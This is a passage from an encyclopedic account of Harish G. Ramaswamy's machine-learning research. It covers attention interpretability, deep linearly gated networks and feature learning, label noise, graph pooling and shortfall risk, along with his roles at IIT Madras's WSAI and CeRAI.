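Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what the model computed, whether or not it looks plausible. Rachel Draelos and Lawrence Carin proposed HiResCAM as a more faithful alternative to Grad-CAM. HiResCAM multiplies each feature map by its gradients point by point, without averaging the gradients first. The library's PyPI page describes HiResCAM as provably faithful for certain models. The library also includes tests that remove the pixels an explanation ranks highest or lowest and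 measure how the score changes.

Ramaswamy wrote *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (2022) with Lakshmi Narayan Pandey and Rahul Vashisht, both in his department. They wrote that measures such as Grad-CAM rest on "local heuristics" and do not guarantee that a decision was based on the relevant part of the input. They looked to attention for a firmer basis for explanation. Ramaswamy made a related criticism of post-hoc explanation in 2025.

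### When attention points to the right place

An attention mechanism gives each part of the input a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and passes the weighted average to the next stage. Because the network uses these weights to make its prediction, people often read them as an explanation. Two 2019 papers took opposing positions on this: *Attention is not Explanation*, by Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace, and *Attention is not not Explanation*, by Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, argued that attention is interpretable in some language tasks and not in others. *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021) still treated the question as open. One study it describes found that the answer depends on the dataset, the model and whether an explanation only has to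 seem plausible to people.

Pandey and colleagues tried to measure objectively how well a captioning model's attention matches the objects it names. They first trained a standard model that divides a picture into 196 patches and weights them afresh for each word it writes. Whenever a caption named an object, they compared the weights with a box that people had drawn around that object. The model had seen no boxes in training. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match, was 0.54, compared with 0.24 for 20 patches chosen at random. This comparison is biased in the model's favor, because spreading weight widely raises the score. Perfectly even weights would score 0.5 against a box covering a quarter of the picture. The model's own top 20 patches scored 0.43, which is a fairer figure and still well above chance.

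Objects in photographs have blurry edges and informative surroundings, so Pandey and colleagues also designed a task with a known right answer. Each input is a mosaic of tiles, and only one, the foreground tile, determines the label. The training data do not indicate which tile that is. A "focus" network scores every tile, softmax turns the scores into weights, and a second network classifies the weighted average of the tiles. They measure interpretability by how often the foreground tile gets the highest weight.

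They found three ways in which such a model can label every mosaic correctly while often focusing on the wrong tile:

- The focus network may score one class below the background. If it does this for birds, the classifier can learn to answer "bird" whenever the average looks like background. Training can end up here even when a perfect solution exists.
- The focus network may be too simple to separate foreground from background at all, and the classifier learns to compensate for its mistakes.
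- The classifier may be so flexible that it does not need any focus. Suppose background tiles have the value 0, cat tiles 9 and dog tiles 18. In a mosaic of nine tiles with equal weights, the average is 1 for a cat and 2 for a dog, which is enough to tell them apart.

In small artificial examples of each kind, accuracy reached 100% while the focus was right only about 70% of the time.

The main experiment used mosaics of nine small photographs, with a car, plane or bird as the foreground. Pandey and colleagues tested whether making the weights sparser, with sparsemax and other methods, improved interpretability. Ramaswamy's 2018 paper with IBM had not tested this. Spherical softmax makes each weight proportional to the square of its score, and the entropy penalty discourages spreading the weights out. Hard attention classifies a single tile instead of an average. The table shows results for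 averaging the raw images and for averaging features from the focus network's sixth layer.

| Method | Accuracy, raw images | Correct focus, raw images | Accuracy, features | Correct focus, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 95.0% | 79.8% | 95.1% | 86.2% |
| Softmax with entropy penalty | 94.8% | 80.0% | 95.4% | 83.6% |
| Sparsemax | 95.8% | 91.4% | 94.2% | 85.5% |
| Spherical softmax | 95.2% | 91.1% | 95.1% | 91.3% |
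| Hard attention | 92.1% | 87.6% | 74.5% | 86.5% |

Pandey and colleagues concluded that sparsemax and spherical softmax can improve interpretability even when accuracy barely changes. Sparsity itself does not seem to explain the improvement. The entropy penalty concentrated the weights without improving the focus on raw images. Spherical softmax did improve that focus, although its weights had about the same entropy as those of ordinary softmax. Sparsemax lost its advantage when the model averaged features, which is closer to how practical systems work. On a second, artificial dataset, hard attention on raw inputs was 97% accurate but focused correctly only 12% of the time.

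### Three ways to train attention

Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2023), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Attention Networks*, asked why the training method makes such a difference. All three methods give each tile a weight. Soft attention, the usual method, classifies the weighted average of the tiles. Hard attention penalises the classifier's error on each tile separately, in proportion to the tile's weight. Marginal likelihood averages the classifier's probability of the correct label across the tiles, using the same weights, and penalises a low average. The three losses are equal when one tile has all the weight, but at the start of training the weights are nearly even.

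Vashisht and Ramaswamy fixed the weight on the foreground tile, trained only the classifier, and measured how much a slightly better focus would then reduce the loss. They also found an exact solution for a simplified case with linear networks and backgrounds that carry no information about the label. The table gives the results of their formulas for 20 classes, a foreground weight of one half, and a classifier trained without limit.

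| Method | Loss | Lowest loss | Rate at which better focus reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft attention | −log p(Σ aⱼxⱼ) | 0 | 0 |
| Hard attention | −Σ aⱼ log p(xⱼ) | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| Marginal likelihood | −log Σ aⱼp(xⱼ) | 0.64 | 1.81 |

With soft attention, the classifier can eventually label the blurred average perfectly, so the focus network gets no signal to improve further. The hard attention and marginal likelihood losses stay above zero until the focus is perfect. With hard attention, five tiles and even weights, four fifths of the classifier's training signal comes from background tiles carrying an irrelevant label. The classifier therefore learns slowly at first, and until it has learned something, finding the right tile brings little benefit. Both problems affect marginal likelihood much less. In the simplified case, all three methods approach the same solution, and marginal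 likelihood does so fastest.

In the trained models, too, soft attention gave confident labels but often put only part of the weight on the right tile, while hard attention usually put almost all or almost none of it there.

Marginal likelihood requires running the classifier on every possible choice of parts. A five-word caption for a picture with 196 patches has 196⁵, or about 290 billion, choices. Vashisht and Ramaswamy therefore proposed a hybrid that needs less computation, which starts with soft attention and then switches to hard attention. Their main measure was the share of examples in which the probability of the correct label and the weight on the relevant part were both high, generally above 0.8. Each cell in the table gives this share followed by accuracy, with the same computing time for every method.

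| Dataset | Hard | Soft | Hybrid | Marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 mosaics, 5 tiles | 37.8 / 63.3 | 37.1 / 75.3 | 59.0 / 76.6 | 62.0 / 77.9 |
| CIFAR-10 mosaics, 20 tiles | 1.9 / 42.1 | 23.8 / 65.2 | 38.2 / 66.0 | 47.2 / 71.0 |
| CIFAR-100 mosaics, 5 tiles | 13.6 / 46.6 | 79.2 / 83.2 | 83.2 / 80.0 | 77.5 / 79.7 |
| CIFAR-100 mosaics, 20 tiles | 1.7 / 8.2 | 67.0 / 72.2 | 66.8 / 71.0 | 66.5 / 69.0 |
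| HateXplain, standard word vectors | 2.7 / 54.3 | 4.6 / 51.6 | 21.6 / 54.6 | 22.6 / 54.6 |
| HateXplain, self-attention | 23.4 / 49.8 | 9.2 / 49.6 | 24.6 / 49.0 | 19.2 / 44.7 |

The hybrid did much better than soft attention on the CIFAR-10 mosaics and on HateXplain, a collection of posts labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. On CIFAR-100, it gained four points with five tiles but lost about three points of accuracy, and it gained nothing with 20 tiles. For image captions, where the threshold for the weight was only 0.3, the share rose from 23.2% to 24.2%.

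Even the best method met both conditions on only about a quarter of the HateXplain posts. In that dataset, the "relevant part" was the words that human annotators had highlighted as reasons for the label. A network may use other words to reach the same label, so a mismatch with the annotators does not prove that its attention weights are unfaithful.

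## The Wadhwani School, CeRAI and research on feature learning, 2024 to 2026

In 2024 IIT Madras founded the Wadhwani School of Data Science and Artificial Intelligence (WSAI), and Ramaswamy moved there from the computer science department. The addresses on his papers suggest that he moved between April and August of that year. *Half-Space Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Lorik, Ramaswamy and Lakshminarayanan, 2024), a preprint from April, gives a computer science e-mail address for him, while *Graph Classification with GNNs* (Kumar and Ramaswamy, 2024), from August, lists him in both departments. His 2025 papers give a data science address. WSAI's *Core-Faculty* page includes him, but his official Vidwan profile and WSAI's *Learning Theory and Optimisation* page still place him in computer science.

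The Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) also lists him, and his profile there gives his university post but no separate role. The centre opened in May 2023 with $1 million from Google (Ranganath, 2023, *IIT Madras establishes center for responsible AI; Google contributes USD 1 million*). Its three research themes, according to IIT Madras, are making AI understandable, AI and safety, and AI and society.

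CeRAI's *Making AI Understandable* page lists his 2022 paper on attention and a project with Arun Rajkumar and Chandrashekar Lakshminarayanan, both also at WSAI. The project, *Paradigms, Interpretable Models, Algorithms for AI-based Human in the Loop Learning*, concerns systems that learn from people while those people adapt to the system. The project description, which reports no results, outlines a plan to apply the work to NPTEL, an Indian provider of online courses. The team wants to predict which students will drop out, offer help such as links to prerequisite videos, and give an understandable reason for each intervention.

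Apart from his 2021 remarks on explaining neural networks, Ramaswamy does not appear to have made any public statements on AI risk or governance. CeRAI's November 2026 white paper, *A Frugal AI Framework for India*, argues for using the smallest AI model that meets a given need. He is not among its five named contributors.

### Two accounts of what a network learns

Much of his research in these years, with Lakshminarayanan, Yadav Mahesh Lorik and Prithaj Banerjee, is about how neural networks learn features. A feature is any property of the input that helps determine the label, such as the presence of a wheel in a photograph. In feature learning, a network adapts its internal representation to the data during training.

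One theory is that neural networks hardly learn features at all and instead resemble kernel machines, which measure how similar a new input is to each training example and take a weighted vote. The measure of similarity, or kernel, is fixed, and training sets only the weights of the vote. Theorists have proved that an extremely wide network with suitable starting weights behaves like such a machine. Its internal features barely change from their random starting values, and training only recombines them. Lorik and colleagues objected that these proofs require far more units than real networks have, and that the equivalent kernel machines are less accurate than ordinary networks on most tasks.

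In a rival account, networks learn a hierarchy in which each layer builds more complex features from those of the layer before. Deep networks can represent some functions with exponentially fewer parameters than shallow ones. But a network that can represent a function will not necessarily learn it, and other researchers have proved that gradient descent cannot find certain hierarchical structures. Lorik and colleagues knew of no example in which a network had discovered an existing hierarchy in its data.

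They took a position in between, arguing that early in training, while the error is still high, networks learn simple, non-linear features suited to the data, and later combine them linearly.

### A network with straight boundaries

In a standard network, each unit, called a ReLU, computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive (the unit is "on") or zero otherwise (it is "off"). For any input, the signal travels only along paths of units that are on. A unit in a later layer depends on earlier units that may be off, so the boundary at which it switches is bent. The region of inputs for which a whole path is on can also consist of separate pieces. This makes it very hard to list a network's boundaries.

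The deep linearly gated network (DLGN) has two sets of weights instead of one. The first set determines which units are on, using only linear operations. Every unit, in whatever layer, therefore switches on or off according to which side of a single hyperplane the input lies. (A hyperplane is a flat boundary, like a line in two dimensions or a plane in three.) The second set determines how much each path contributes. The output is

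ŷ(x) = Σ g_π f_π(x), summed over all paths π.

Here f_π(x) is 1 if every unit on the path is on and 0 otherwise, and g_π is the product of the second set's weights along the path. The predicted label is +1 if ŷ is positive and −1 if it is negative.

Suppose the first layer has units A and B, the second has C and D, and the four paths have these values:

| Path | A–C | A–D | B–C | B–D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
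| Value | 3 | −1 | 2 | −5 |

For an input that turns on A, B and C, the output is 3 + 2 = 5. If the input crosses D's hyperplane, the other two paths also turn on, the output falls to −1 and the label changes. Where B is off, crossing the same hyperplane only lowers the output from 3 to 2, and the label stays the same. Whether crossing the hyperplane changes the label therefore depends on which units in the other layer are on.

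A network with four layers of 20 units has 160,000 paths but only 80 hyperplanes, so one can list every place where its output can jump. A computer does not need to go through the paths one by one, and running a DLGN takes less than twice as much computation as running a ReLU network with the same number of units. In training, a smooth curve replaces the on/off switch because gradient descent cannot work with a sudden jump.

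Researchers could learn little about ordinary networks from the DLGN if it performed much worse than they do. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Lorik and colleagues measured an accuracy of 73.2% for a five-layer DLGN, 72.2% for a ReLU network and 40.8% for a purely linear one. With a larger design, ResNet, the DLGN version did slightly worse than the ReLU version. On a simple two-dimensional problem, a DLGN whose hyperplanes stayed at their random starting positions had great difficulty fitting the data, so the movement of the hyperplanes matters.

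### Do jumps in the labels attract the network's boundaries?

Banerjee, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2025) proposed an explanation for this movement in *Deep Networks Learn Features from Local Discontinuities in the Label Function*, a paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). They hypothesized that places where the true label jumps from one value to the other attract the network's boundaries during training.

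To measure how sharply a boundary separates the labels within a region R, they defined

γ = ½ × |average label on one side − average label on the other|,

with labels of +1 and −1. A value of 1 means the boundary separates the labels in R perfectly, and 0 means it does not help at all. Take a square divided into quarters, with +1 in the top left and bottom right and −1 in the other two. Over the whole square, the vertical dividing line has a γ of 0, because each side is half positive and half negative. In the top half alone, its γ is 1. Banerjee and colleagues argue that this is why networks benefit from several layers: the other layers restrict a unit to a region where a boundary that looks useless overall becomes worth finding.

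They tested the idea on data labelled by oblique decision trees, whose branches test a weighted sum of inputs instead of a single input. Each branch corresponds to a hyperplane, so the true jumps are known. They designed the trees so that the first branch, the root, has equal numbers of both labels on each side. Standard tree-learning algorithms choose the split that best separates the labels at each step, which gives them no basis for choosing the root.

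In the main experiment, the 30,000 training points each had 100 input values, and the tree had 15 internal nodes (branching points). The DLGN had four layers of 20 units, giving it 80 hyperplanes. The distance between two hyperplanes ranges from 0, if they coincide, to about 1.41, if they are perpendicular. Before training, the network hyperplane closest to each node was 1.17 to 1.28 away, an angle of more than 70 degrees. After training, the closest was 0.05 to 0.10 away, or about three to six degrees. Thirteen of the 80 hyperplanes ended within 0.3 of the root, while each of the other nodes had one to five within that distance.

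Part of this result follows from the network's accuracy, since a DLGN could hardly predict well on data like these without hyperplanes close to those of the tree. The crowding of hyperplanes around the root's is more informative, because the root offers almost no immediate gain in accuracy. Banerjee and colleagues conjecture that a boundary attracts hyperplanes in proportion to the size of the region where it separates the labels, which is largest for the root, but they leave the proof to future work.

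A wider network did worse at finding the whole tree. With 100 units per layer, 27 of its 400 hyperplanes ended near the root, but four other nodes had no hyperplane within 0.3. Banerjee and colleagues think this happens because gradient descent is greedy, pushing many units towards the same feature and leaving others undiscovered.

The evidence comes from small networks, two-label problems and trees whose flat boundaries are the kind a DLGN can represent. It does not show that boundaries move the same way in a ReLU network trained on photographs or text, although Banerjee and colleagues believe the insight applies generally.

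### Reading a decision tree off the network

If the root attracts the most hyperplanes, one should be able to find it without knowing the tree. Banerjee and colleagues train a DLGN on all the data, group its hyperplanes by similarity and take the center of the largest group as the root of a new tree. That hyperplane splits the data in two, and they repeat the procedure on each part with a new DLGN until a subset is too small or contains only one label. The tree's hyperplanes are taken from the networks and need no further training.

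The table shows accuracy on new data for three synthetic datasets, each labelled by a tree with four levels of branches. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Method | 20 inputs | 100 inputs | 500 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLGN | 96.1% | 94.3% | 65.1% |
| Tree extracted from DLGNs | 93.1% | 88.2% | 62.5% |
| ReLU network | 90.6% | 82.3% | 62.1% |
| Kernel machine (support vector machine) | 76.5% | 66.8% | 62.3% |
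| Best other tree-learning method | 84.9% | 64.7% | 61.3% |
| Random forest | 65.9% | 58.8% | 54.6% |

On the first two datasets, the extracted tree was more accurate than the ReLU network and far more accurate than the other tree methods. With 500 inputs, every method did poorly, and the DLGN led the kernel machine by less than three points. The 50,000 training points were not enough for the DLGN to make good use of any attraction that exists on that dataset.

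Banerjee and colleagues compare the procedure to a mechanic showing that they understand a car by taking it apart and building other machines from the pieces. They do not propose the procedure as a new way to learn decision trees.

They also compared the DLGN with other methods on 20 real datasets with two labels, including income records, spam and bank marketing. It was more accurate than a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on nine datasets, less accurate on eight and equal on three. Most differences were small, and the largest was on electricity data, where the forest scored 87.6% and the DLGN 82.8%. The experiments limited the forests to 100 trees with at most ten levels each, which may have reduced their accuracy. The DLGN was more accurate than ReLU networks on 18 datasets, equal on one and less accurate on one. The comparison did not include extracted trees,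 so it does not show whether the extraction works on real data.

### The criticism of post-hoc explanation

In the ICLR paper, Banerjee and colleagues also argue for building an interpretable network instead of explaining an ordinary one after training. They write that all post-hoc methods based on local approximations "suffer from a lack of faithfulness guarantees", citing Grad-CAM and LIME, a method that fits a simple model to a network's behavior around one input. Ramaswamy had raised a similar objection to Grad-CAM in his 2022 paper on attention. The ICLR paper does not test any post-hoc method or mention Ramaswamy's own Ablation-CAM, which also explains one prediction at a time and has no such guarantee.

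The DLGN avoids the problem because its path formula is the model itself, not an approximation. The model is still hard to understand, because a person cannot read 160,000 path values and a hyperplane in 100 dimensions is a list of 100 weights. The extracted tree is much smaller, but it is a separate, less accurate model, so it does not fully explain the network it came from. The method also cannot explain a ReLU network already in use.

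### Label noise, graphs and rare large errors

The DLGN papers are about how a network finds a useful boundary. *Impact of Label Noise on Learning Complex Features* (Vashisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) is about which boundary it learns when several would work. Networks tend to rely on the simplest feature available, such as the background of a photograph instead of the bird in it, and then fail when that feature no longer matches the label. Vashisht and colleagues first trained networks on data in which 10% of the labels were wrong, then trained them again on the correct labels.

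The researchers scrambled the simplest feature in artificial data where several features were each enough to predict the label. Accuracy was 50.3% after ordinary training, no better than guessing, and 64.2% after the two-stage method, so the network had begun to use other features. On photographs of land and water birds, accuracy on birds shown against the other group's background rose from 38.5% to 44.1%, still worse than guessing. Accuracy on birds against their usual background fell from 85.2% to 78.1%, which appears to conflict with the paper's statement that the method does not hurt performance.

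Wrong labels can also do harm if they stay in the training data. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025), a theoretical study by other researchers, found that a two-layer network first learns the useful signal from correctly labelled examples, then memorises the wrongly labelled ones and becomes less accurate on new data. Vashisht and colleagues restored the correct labels before the second stage.

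Kumar and Ramaswamy studied a similar choice in graph neural networks, which classify graphs of connected nodes, such as the atoms in a molecule. The network updates each node with information from its neighbors, and a "pooling" step then combines the nodes into a single description of the graph. Each training graph either contained a connected chain of an orange, a blue and a green node or lacked at least one of the three colors. A network could therefore succeed by detecting the chain or just the presence of all three colors.

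To find out which, Kumar and Ramaswamy tested the networks on 10,000 graphs that contained all three colors, but unconnected. A network that averaged over the nodes classified every graph as containing the chain, while one that weighted the nodes by attention did so for only 60. They also proved, for a one-layer network under simplifying assumptions, that training with attention pooling favors connected structures. In real molecules and proteins with planted patterns, attention behaved the same way, but averaging was less consistent, classifying 86% of test graphs as containing the chain in one dataset and about 30% in the other two. Kumar and Ramaswamy suggest attention for predicting chemical reactions, where the arrangement of atoms matters, and averaging for detecting toxic heavy metals, where their presence may be enough. A 2025 conference paper listed in *Harish G. Ramaswamy* applies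 graphs to CTA scans, which are medical images of blood vessels.

Ramaswamy and Prashanth (2025), in *Optimizing Shortfall Risk Metric for Learning Regression Models*, returned to the theory of performance measures. Regression means predicting a number, and the usual goal is to minimise the average squared error. That average can hide rare but very large errors. Shortfall risk, a measure from finance, penalises them more heavily. For a squared error Z it is

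the smallest t for which the average of ℓ(Z − t) is at most λ,

where ℓ is an increasing convex function and λ is the tolerated level.

Suppose ℓ counts only the amount by which the error exceeds t, and λ is 0.5. Model A always has a squared error of 3. Model B has a squared error of 0 in 80% of cases and 10 in the rest, so its average is 2. B has a lower average error than A but a higher shortfall risk, 7.5 compared with 2.5, because its average excess over t falls to 0.5 only when t reaches 7.5.

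Shortfall risk, like the G-mean, is not a simple average over examples, so ordinary training cannot minimise it directly. As in Ramaswamy's 2024 journal paper with Narasimhan, the solution relies on mixing models at random, which here makes the set of achievable error distributions convex. Ramaswamy and Prashanth proved that shortfall risk never switches between rising and falling along a straight line between two distributions. A search that repeatedly halves the range of possible values can therefore find the minimum by solving an ordinary training problem at each step. The 2024 paper used this approach for confusion matrices, which have a fixed number of entries, whereas an error distribution can have infinitely many values. To Ramaswamy and Prashanth's knowledge, nobody had previously used shortfall risk in supervised learning. Their paper contains proofs but no experiments, so how well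 the method works in practice remains open. Ramaswamy's bibliography lists no papers from 2026.
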